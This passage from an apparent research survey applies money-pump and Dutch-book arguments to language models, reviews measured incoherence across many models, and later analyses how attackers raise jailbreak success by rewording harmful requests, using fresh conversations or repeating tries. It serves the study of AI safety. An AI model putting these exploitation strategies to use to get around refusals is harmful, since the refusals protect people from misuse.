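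Rabinowicz concludes that money-pump arguments support only the conditional advice that an agent should have coherent preferences if it is going to make its decisions separately. The alternative, making several decisions together, is fairly easy when all the offers are available at once. It is harder when they arrive over months, because the combinations multiply and because a person may have little control over their later choices.

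The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that when offers are spread over time, the agent never chooses an option worse than another it has. At the first offer it cannot choose to refuse everything, because it can only predict what it will do later. On Levi's view, the agent pays something like a tax on its preferences, and paying a tax is not irrational. Rabinowicz replied that we can suppose the agent is able to settle the whole sequence in advance but fails to do so, which makes the case parallel to accepting a set of bets one by one. This dispute matters less for the security of AI systems than for the theory of rationality, because the exploiter collects the money whichever view is right.

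### The argument that language models are disunified

A language model that answers each question in a new conversation is an extreme case of deciding one issue at a time, because its context contains nothing from the other conversations. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that such a model is bound to be exploitable. A coherent agent compares actions by their expected value, whereas a language model produces the answer that is likely to follow the text of the question. Goldstein claims that predicting likely text is a different kind of calculation from comparing expected values and cannot reliably imitate it.

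In Goldstein's main example, someone asks a model in separate conversations which of two actions it would rather perform. Its answers behave as if it had spread its confidence over four rankings of the actions A, B and C:

| Ranking | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| B > C > A | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C > A > B | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
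| C > B > A | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the software always takes the most likely answer, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. This cycle comes from taking a majority on each pair separately, even though none of the four rankings is cyclic. The same thing happened with the agent that preferred whichever option won on two criteria out of three. If the majorities stay the same when each choice carries a small fee, a trader can charge the model for each swap until it is back to the option it started with.

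When the software samples its answers instead, accepting each offer with a probability of 0.6, three offers in a row all succeed with a probability of 0.6³, or about 0.22. But a trader who can repeat a refused offer in a new conversation needs an average of 1/0.6 attempts for each exchange, or five for the whole circle. Goldstein points out that under sampling a model becomes exploitable as soon as it gives any probability to two different rankings. A trader who can keep asking can exploit such a model whether or not its preferences count as incoherent. They may not, since a model that picks A over B 95 times in 100 seems to prefer A, with some noise.

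Goldstein's second example is a Dutch book. Suppose two horses, Red and Blue, are in the same race, so that at most one of them can win. The model entertains three hypotheses about their chances:

| Hypothesis | Probability the model gives it | Red wins | Blue wins | Red or Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

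A casino asks the model, in separate conversations, for its fair price on tickets that pay $100. For Red, the most likely answer is $30, with a probability of 0.4 against 0.3 for each alternative. For Blue, it is $40. For "Red or Blue", the second and third hypotheses both give $30, so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and is more likely than $70. The model therefore buys a Red ticket for $30 and a Blue ticket for $40, and sells a "Red or Blue" ticket for $30, which leaves it down $40 before the race. The result of the race doesn't change that loss, because the model collects $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on another if either horse wins, and no ticket pays if neither does.

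A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses, which gives prices of $21, $25 and $46. The first two add up to the third. The loss comes from picking the most likely hypothesis for each question instead. An operator could avoid this particular loss by sampling many answers to each question and using their average, which approaches the same three prices.

### What the derivations assume

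Goldstein makes two assumptions about the probabilities a model gives its answers. The first, "semantic coherence", is that these probabilities depend on what a question means and are consistent across related questions. A model that satisfies it is as likely to answer yes to "Is this true?" as to answer no to "Is this not true?" Real models sometimes violate this assumption. Goldstein cites experiments in which a model trained on a sentence stating that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space could not correctly answer who the first woman in space was. This weakness was much smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

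Without the assumption, a model might be able to avoid incoherence by treating its answers about Red and Blue as basic and forcing its answer about "Red or Blue" to fit them, even where its training text pointed to a different answer. Goldstein thinks this would make the model worse at predicting text, so training would tend to work against it, but leaves open whether it is possible.

Under the first assumption, a model's probabilities depend only on meaning, so it would refuse a harmful request equally often in any wording with the same meaning. Goldstein does not discuss this consequence for misuse. The derivations therefore do not support the claim that attackers succeed by rewording a request. They do support the claim about repeating one, because a model's sampled answers can vary even when the question stays the same.

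The second assumption is that the model remains uncertain. If it assigned more than half of the probability to one ranking, and the software always took the most likely answer, the answers would follow that ranking on every pair and there would be no cycle. Goldstein argues that models will stay uncertain because human text is varied and because training penalises extreme predictions. This is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, but less convincing for one that has had further training, which Goldstein sets aside as irrelevant to the argument. Refusal training, for example, pushes the probability of one answer close to 1. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers could also average the three hypotheses to reach a price, although it might reason differently in the next conversation.

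Goldstein's argument thus supports a weaker claim than the title. The examples show that a system that picks likely answers can be incoherent even when its underlying probabilities contain no errors, and they identify the conditions under which this happens. Goldstein grants that the extent of incoherent choice depends on how much the model's likely rankings disagree, which has to be measured. Having coherent beliefs internally would not help the model, since an exploiter trades only with its outputs.

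### The model and the context

The derivations also depend on asking each question in a separate conversation. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its context. If it has given Red a 30 per cent chance and Blue 40 per cent, it can use those answers to give "Red or Blue" 70 per cent. Goldstein finds no barrier in principle to coherence within a conversation, and so distinguishes two agents whose preferences might be in question. One is the model across all its conversations, which is incoherent if the argument succeeds. The other is the agent of a particular context, which forms when the conversation begins and may develop consistent preferences during it. Like a resolute chooser, this agent can pick A over C after picking A over B and B over C, even though the model would have picked C in a new conversation.

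Whoever opens the conversations decides which of the two they deal with. Goldstein has in mind people who use this power to control a hostile AI system, but an attacker can use it against a benign one. Most of the escapes then fail, because they depend on information that a fresh context does not contain:

| Escape | What the system needs | If each offer comes in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | Knowledge of the later offers | Fails, unless the attacker announces them |
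| Keeping to a plan | The plan | Fails for a plan made during a conversation |
| Thornley's rule | A record of what it has turned down | Fails |
| Walking away after a loss | A record of its losses | Fails for the model, though an operator with records can cut the attacker off |
| Deciding everything together | All the offers in view | Fails |

Fresh contexts are less useful to an attacker for pumping money than for misuse. In a money pump, something the system owns, such as a contract or a bank balance, has to carry over from one exchange to the next. Whoever keeps track of it can show the model the record before each trade, and the model could then follow Thornley's rule or walk away. An attacker who wants harmful answers doesn't have this problem, because only the answers need to carry over and the attacker keeps those.

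If the developer sets a plan in training or in the standing instructions included in every context, an attacker cannot remove it by starting a new conversation. One such plan is "Never help with this kind of attack". The model can follow this plan without remembering earlier requests, but it must recognise the attack however the attacker describes it in the new conversation.

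## How incoherent present language models are

How much an exploiter could gain from a language model depends on how incoherent its answers are. Researchers can measure incoherence without knowing which answers are right, because it is a conflict among the answers. A common measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by treating the answers as prices.

### Incoherence as profit

Since probabilities are open to a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent, Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to test language models by looking for one. An experimenter asks a model how likely each of several logically related events is. Each answer becomes the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, and a computer then searches for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit:

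profit = max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σ *b*ᵢ · (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], where Σ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it does not. The trader buys *b*ᵢ tickets on event *i*, or sells them if *b*ᵢ is negative. The minimum is the trader's profit in the worst outcome for a given set of bets, and the maximum is the largest such profit over all allowed sets of bets. The cap on the total stake keeps the profit finite, since the trader could otherwise keep doubling a winning set of bets. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

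An agent that assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a claim and its denial scores 0.01 on this measure. Goldstein's horse race, where the model loses $40 on three $100 tickets, scores about 0.13.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, work through a real case. They asked a model about a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. Its answers did not add up:

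| Event | Model's probability | Trader's bet | Cash at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fall of up to one standard deviation | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a ticket | −$0.1333 |
| A rise of less than one standard deviation | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a ticket | −$0.1278 |
| Either of these | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a ticket | +$0.2722 |
| Total | | | +$0.0111 |

If the return lands in either range, the trader collects on one of the bought tickets and pays out the same amount on the sold one. If it lands outside both, no ticket pays. The trader keeps 1.1 cents in every case. The score also measures how far the answers are from coherence, because raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would make the first two sum to the third.

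A similar test for preferences looks at what someone buys on a fixed budget. Suppose that apples cost $2 and oranges $1 on Monday, and a shopper with $9 buys four apples and one orange. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the shopper spends $9 on one apple and four oranges. On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket for $6. If the shopper prefers more fruit to less, no stable ranking of baskets explains both choices. If the prices keep alternating, a trader can buy each basket on the day it costs $6 and sell it to the shopper on the day they will pay $9. The trader makes $6 from the shopper's $18 of spending, which is a money pump index of one third. Andrews notes that such indices are positive exactly when the choices fit no stable ranking, but can jump when a choice changes slightly.

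Language models have scored well on a related index, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the choices are consistent. The fruit shopper would score two thirds. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in decisions about risk, time, other people and food, higher than human subjects in comparable experiments. But each decision involved only two goods and there were relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to make inconsistent choices. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent.

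According to Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues built Dutch books and money pumps against language models in 2025. Their work shows that the models' contradictions are exploitable in the narrow sense, at least by an experimenter who sets up the trades.

### Dutch books against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar ran the largest of these tests. They drew 100 stock-days (a particular stock on a particular date) from between August and December 2025. For each, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a fresh session, to imitate users who ask separately, and required answers to four decimal places.

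The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. A trader betting against it could guarantee an average profit of about 0.2 per cent of the stake, or $2 on $1,000 worth of tickets. The profit was at least 0.1 per cent on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1 per cent on six. Rounding could account for no more than 0.005 per cent. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 19.9 per cent, or $199 on the same stake, which is more than in Goldstein's invented horse race.

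The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but neither quality guarantees the other. For example, a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

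The comparison also shows that a newer or generally more capable model can be less coherent. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 all came out after GPT-OSS-120B but were less coherent on this test. Andrews and Sarkar left every model on its provider's default reasoning setting, so part of the difference may come from how long each model reasoned before answering. They had also picked GPT-OSS-120B for closer study because it looked unusually coherent in earlier trials on other data.

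They then changed the questions to GPT-OSS-120B one feature at a time:

| Change | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Adding how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Telling the model to count past returns and start from those proportions | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
| Asking about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
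| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Averaging five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Adding a short, irrelevant note from the user | Higher for most notes, by up to about ten times |

The irrelevant notes were one-line conversational remarks. One user mentioned having had coffee, another was anxious about the stock, and a third reported a phone battery at 70 per cent. The largest increases came from the notes of a user who felt optimistic and of one who admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70 per cent. A guess or a mood might carry some information about a stock, so it could reasonably change a forecast. But the forecasts for all 14 events should then have changed together so that they still fit one distribution, and they did not.

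Averaging helped little because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of the questions. Its incoherence is therefore mostly a stable response to how each question is phrased. In Goldstein's sampling argument, by contrast, a trader profits because the answers vary.

The trader made a larger profit when the questions had more logical connections. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks separately and jointly, the joint questions alone added 0.0024 to the profit, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Some increase is inevitable, because extra questions can only add opportunities for a contradiction. But the profit also rose when they kept the number of questions the same and chose ones that were more closely connected logically.

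### Separate conversations and different formats

GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect score when it was given all 14 events at once supports the suspicion that models contradict themselves mainly because they cannot see their other answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this directly on 30 scenarios about politics, economics, technology and society. They looked for three kinds of contradiction: probabilities that do not add up to one, a higher probability for an event than for a broader one that contains it, and different probabilities for two descriptions of the same event, which is framing dependence in beliefs.

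When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and contradiction. When all the questions were in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting set of beliefs to apply them to. They recorded whether a Dutch book existed but not how much it would earn, so some of the violations may be tiny.

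*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) at first seems to contradict this. Dragonevskiy tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on logically related statements about real and invented things. Before the experiment, Dragonevskiy preregistered a rule for abandoning the study: if the median profit within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model, incoherence would be too small to pursue. The medians were between 0.000 and 0.024, so by that rule the models' incoherence was too small to pursue.

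A preregistered null result deserves weight, because the researcher could not choose a more dramatic measure after seeing the data. But two of Dragonevskiy's later analyses limit what we can conclude from it. In one, the largest model was almost completely certain of nearly everything, including statements about invented things. A model that always answers "certainly" or "certainly not" passes many consistency checks even if its beliefs aren't sensible.

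The other comparison is between question formats. Dragonevskiy put the same statements to the models as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. A trader who bought bets on each statement in the cheaper format and sold them in the other would have made an average guaranteed profit of 0.02 to 0.15 per unit staked, depending on the model. For the largest model, the profit exceeded 0.25 on 13 per cent of the statements. That model was consistent about capital cities but very inconsistent about which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer. Because this comparison was unplanned, it is weaker evidence than the null result, but it agrees with the experiments by Filbry and colleagues.

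Dragonevskiy also proves that training on human text can produce this pattern. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. Each author has a usual style, and 80 per cent of the text in that style is theirs. A perfect predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first author's style and 0.2 in the second's. A trader can buy a ticket from the model for 20 cents in the second style, sell it back for 80 in the first, and keep the 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. Training on more text of the same kind does not close this gap.

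In the training text, the model is right to treat style as evidence, because style indicates which author is probably writing. But when the model is in use, the person asking the question chooses the style, and that choice doesn't indicate whether the claim is true. Goldstein assumes semantic coherence, which rules this problem out.

### Rankings, labels and positions

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, provides the most optimistic evidence about preferences. They gave language models pairs of statements about the state of the world, recorded which statement the models preferred, and looked for cycles. The chance of finding a cycle fell sharply as models grew, to below 1 per cent in the largest. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. On this evidence, the simplest kind of money pump, the dean's three contracts,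 would rarely work on large models.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes that conclusion with a finer test. A language model wrote seven versions of each statement drawn from a set of 146, ranging from three that were worse in some particular respect to three that were better. A model with coherent values should respond to these versions in a consistent order. Over 100 such series, current models were less coherent than the earlier work had suggested, and reasoning seemed to affect coherence more than size did.

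The two results may be compatible. Unrelated statements often differ greatly in value, so they are easy to rank, while neighbouring steps on a ladder differ little. People's cycles also tend to involve nearly equal options. Reasoning also helped in a 2026 study that Andrews summarises. Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, but substantially fewer when models wrote out more reasoning before answering.

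Even older models seldom showed cyclic preferences. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on sets of gambles from earlier experiments on people. In one set, the chance of winning rises in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 while the prize falls from $5 to $4. Psychologists have long used such gambles to look for cycles in human choices. Only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons gave substantial evidence of intransitive choice, and all 11 came from versions further trained for conversation rather than those trained only to predict text.

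In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) separate the parts of a choice that models handle well from those they handle badly. They asked 12 models to choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and to answer immediately with a single letter. Every model passed the test of preferring an investment to one with a lower return and a higher risk. Between 86 and 100 per cent of the three-way comparisons were free of cycles.

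The models did much worse at ignoring features that should not matter. When both letters stood for the same investment, an unbiased chooser would pick each letter half the time and score 1, while one that always picked the same letter would score 0. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias is harmless when the options are identical. It can change the outcome only when two different options are nearly equal in value.

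They also added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. This should leave the odds between the original pair unchanged. The score for this test is

2 / (1 + *f*)

where *f* is the factor by which those odds change. Llama 3.1 8B did best with 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 17 per cent. Gemma 4 31B did worst with 0.122, which corresponds to a factor of about 15.

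The good results on cycles may overstate how consistent a model's choices would be when someone is trying to exploit it. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of investments in both orders and averaged the results before checking for cycles, and Song and colleagues also combined the two orders. Combining the orders is a sensible way to find out whether a model has an underlying ranking, but an exploiter can use whichever order suits them.

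Models are also less consistent about how much they prefer something than about which option they prefer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's wishes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. It also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another. If a model values one flight at $400 and another at $300, for example, its answers about the price difference should agree with that $100 gap.

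The models' answers were often inconsistent. For each model, Ford and colleagues found the set of dollar values that best fit all the answers and measured the remaining error. This was 2 to 6 per cent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. The two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six of 48 comparisons per model. A trader who can name prices could use the inconsistent amounts, but someone who only wants to change a model's choice would have to find one of these few reversals. The answers were also estimates of what somebody else would pay, so they show that the models' judgments are inconsistent, but not necessarily that their own preferences are.

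### Stated beliefs and actions

A Dutch-book score matters more if the model acts on the probabilities it states. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do so in medical diagnosis. In one conversation, they asked a model how likely a patient was to have a certain condition. In another, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

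If the stated probability contains everything the model believes about the patient, learning whether the patient is actually ill should not help predict the model's decision. It helped in all 16 combinations of model and medical data set. But the mismatch was often mild. Learning the truth improved the predictions by 0 to about 23 per cent, and in 15 of the 16 combinations, a higher stated probability reliably made a positive diagnosis more likely relative to a negative one. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities better did not always have more coherent probabilities, so a low Dutch-book profit is weak evidence that a model will act consistently.

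*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found larger gaps. After seeing new evidence, some models gave probabilities that differed by as much as 30 per cent on average from what their earlier answers implied. On a betting market, models often bet against the outcome they considered more likely. This was true even of models that answered accurately or whose confidence matched their success rate.

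Later work suggests that the gap is closing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers models that give an event a 60 per cent chance but turn down a bet on it at two to one. Such conflicts were much less common in the most capable models. In weaker models, the conflicting answers sometimes seemed to come from a single estimate that the model converted into numbers differently for each kind of question.

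### Which models these results cover

None of these studies tested the strongest public models of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The closest models tested were the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 models in the stock experiment.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Andrews and Sarkar | 15, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Ford and colleagues | 6, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
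| Buchanan and Foster | 12 answering without reasoning, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o |
| Filbry and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout |
| Dragonevskiy | 4 small open models |
| Song and colleagues | 10 versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 |

The newest models probably form fewer cycles and contradict themselves less within a conversation, since both size and reasoning seem to help. Their consistency across separate conversations is harder to predict. In the stock experiment, which used separate sessions, an older open model did better than several newer and more capable ones.

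### What an attacker could use

Andrews and Sarkar describe their profits as a measure of incoherence, not as financial returns, and nobody has to trade at a language model's stated odds. An attacker who wants help with a crime needs the model to assist with a request it would otherwise refuse, not a profit of two dollars in a thousand. The size of an inconsistency does not reliably show whether it can be used for that.

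The system in the earlier example should help a supposed security tester only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that the claim is true. If it puts the probability at 90 per cent under one wording and 95 per cent under another, it is incoherent but refuses both times. With probabilities of 98.5 and 99.5 per cent, the contradiction is much smaller, but the system helps when given the second wording.

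Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* for statistical models that update their predictions on new data. They call a model "action coherent" if removing its inconsistencies would not change its decision. In their experiments, measured incoherence indicated how easily a model's decisions could be distorted, but the loss from a distorted decision depended mainly on the model's accuracy. They call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict", which also seems the right way to read a Dutch-book score when assessing the risk of misuse.

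No study in this group included a harmful request. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and do not usually train them to give consistent stock forecasts, so refusals could be much more consistent than the answers measured here. They could also be less consistent, since attackers search for exceptions and the researchers here mostly did not. The experiments do identify conditions under which models contradict themselves more often, such as separate conversations, a change of format and irrelevant personal remarks. An attacker can easily create all of these. Asking the related questions together removes most of the contradictions, but an attacker has no reason to do that.

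How much such conditions would matter depends on how firmly the model refuses. Suppose an irrelevant detail multiplied the odds of getting help by 15, which is how much the useless third investment changed the worst model's odds of choosing between the other two. A request that succeeds once in 100 attempts would then succeed about 13 times in 100. One that succeeds once in a million would succeed about 15 times in a million, so an attacker would still need tens of thousands of attempts.

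## Asking for the same thing in different words

If a model's refusals depend on how a request is framed, attackers can get very different behaviour from it than ordinary users do. Ordinary users phrase a request however it occurs to them, while an attacker looks for the phrasing that works best.

### The average and the highest chance of compliance

Take one harmful act and all the equivalent descriptions of it. Let *p*(*d*) be the probability that the model complies with description *d*, and *w*(*d*) the share of users who would choose that description. Then

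average = Σ *w*(*d*) · *p*(*d*)

highest = max *p*(*d*)

A randomly chosen user faces the average value of *p*(*d*), while an attacker looks for the description that maximizes it. If the model satisfies invariance, *p*(*d*) is the same for every description, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording. The model may still be unsafe, since a model that always helps also satisfies invariance.

One weak wording can make a model's highest compliance rate much higher than its average. Suppose there are 25 equally common ways to word a request, and the model complies 0.1 per cent of the time with 24 of them and 20 per cent of the time with the other one. The average rate is about 0.9 per cent, and the highest is 22 times that. An attacker who has learned the weak wording from someone else has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries.

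Real gaps can be much larger. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get around refusals. They then estimated how likely other models were to comply with each version. For a request about spreading xenophobia, which they picked at random as an illustration, the results were:

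| Model | Original wording | Most successful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 1 in 1 million | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

For another request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the best paraphrase reached 14 per cent with Qwen but only about 0.15 per cent with the other two models.

Nobody can measure a chance of one in 8 million by asking a few thousand times. Angell and colleagues instead altered a model's internal activity to make a version that complies more readily, and sampled answers from that version. They counted each harmful answer in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

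chance of harm = average of [ *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) ] · *h*(*x*)

Here *x* is an answer sampled from the altered version, *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are its probabilities under the original and the altered version, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Where harm was common enough to compare, the estimates generally agreed with the results of asking 10,000 times. That check isn't possible for the smallest estimates, so the left-hand column is less certain than the right. The right-hand column matters more to an attacker, and ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

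The highest chance of getting a harmful answer also depends on how many phrasings someone tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They found that the highest chance rises predictably with the number of questions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000, and were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the chance of a useful answer. Still, a developer who has tried a few hundred phrasings may have a good estimate of the average chance but only a lower bound on the highest.

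### Sending the same words again

An attacker who has only one phrasing can send it repeatedly. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attacker who makes 100 tries, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, as noted earlier. The chance is below 100 per cent because, although attackers average one success per 100 tries, some get two or three and others get none.

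| Chance per try | 1 try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

If a refusal is made a hundred times more reliable, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many tries to get past it. For an even chance of success, an attacker needs 69 tries if each has a 1 per cent chance of working, and about 693,000 if each has a one-in-a-million chance. A person typing by hand couldn't make that many tries, but a program might if nobody noticed it.

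Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each, without rewording them. They compared the results with those from runs where the software always chose the most likely continuation.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
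| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These models are small and answer without reasoning first. Another model judged which answers were harmful, and the repetition formula applies to its mistakes too. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly calls one refusal in 10,000 harmful would report at least one false success for 63 per cent of requests after 10,000 tries. The figures in the right-hand column may therefore be too high, especially for requests with only one or two apparent successes.

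Published success rates are hard to compare because attacks may get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a paper that reported an 89 per cent success rate for its own attack and 31 per cent for a rival. Its own attack had 392 tries at each request, while the rival was scored on one. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98 per cent of the time, so the comparison does not show which attack is better.

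Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B without disguising them. With the model's sampling set to be very random, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study scored 88 per cent, though with a slightly different judge. But many of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them shouldn't count as a failure.

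### When tries are not independent

The repetition formula holds for one request with a fixed chance of success, but it can mislead when applied to an average over many requests. Suppose a model complies with 1 per cent of harmful requests on the first try. If every request has a 1 per cent chance on every try, 100 tries at each will get answers to about 63 per cent of them. If instead the model always answers one request in 100 and never answers the rest, 100 tries at each will still get answers to only 1 per cent.

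Real models fall between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. For any single request, the chance of still having failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, roughly as

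−log(average success rate) ≈ *a* · *k*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are positive constants that depend on the model. The easiest requests succeed early, and those that remain have such small chances that further tries add little. Llama 3 8B was the exception: every request succeeded within the number of tries allowed, so no stubborn remainder slowed the average down. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact form of the curve, and argues that the chances vary between requests in a way that produces no clean power law. Either way, a developer who puts an average rate into the simple formula will overestimate how many requests eventually succeed, and underestimate how quickly the weakest ones do.

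Tries can also depend on one another because of how the system runs. If the software always takes the most likely continuation, every try should give the same answer. In practice, small numerical differences can change the answer. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that at this setting Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers in all five runs for 73 per cent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18 per cent. A filter that blocks a particular text will probably block it every time. Within one conversation, an earlier refusal is part of the context and may influence the next answer.

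Rewording a request can get around several of these obstacles because each new phrasing has a new chance of success. It may also be a better use of an attacker's time than repeating the same wording. For example, the contradictions in GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts came mostly from the phrasing of the questions rather than chance.

### When random choice is a fault

Choosing at random is not always incoherent. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee can toss a coin every morning without violating any condition. Let *R* be the utility of refusing a request and *H* the utility of helping, by the system's own preferences. If it helps with probability *q*, its expected utility is

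*q* · *H* + (1 − *q*) · *R* = *R* − *q* · (*R* − *H*)

When helping and refusing have equal value (*H* = *R*), the probability of helping, *q*, makes no difference. When refusing is better, any increase in *q* makes the result worse, so the best choice is to refuse every time. A system that should refuse but helps once in 100 tries has either failed to act on its preference or has no stable preference.

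Larsen's experiment suggests that models are least consistent where the right answer is disputed. It put 876 harmful requests to four models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the sampling temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of requests did not get the same verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) in every run. Counting partial help as refusal reduced the average from 25 to 11 per cent. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable: in 89 per cent of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. None of the requests about self-harm were that unstable. Inconsistency about quoting a song is not very worrying if the model is close to indifferent between quoting it and refusing.

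The more serious cases are the 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request in which at least one run gave full help. In half of these, an attacker would need about two tries or fewer on average. This figure makes attacks look easier than they are, because a request that works only once in a thousand tries will seldom work in 20 runs, so most such requests are left out. The judge also added some noise. For 6 per cent of the requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers, the judge's verdicts on those answers differed.

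Repetition also favours the attacker because they can ask again after a refusal, but the model cannot take back an answer they have read. If the model has even a small chance of helping on each try, it will eventually help anyone who keeps asking.

### Grammar and single words

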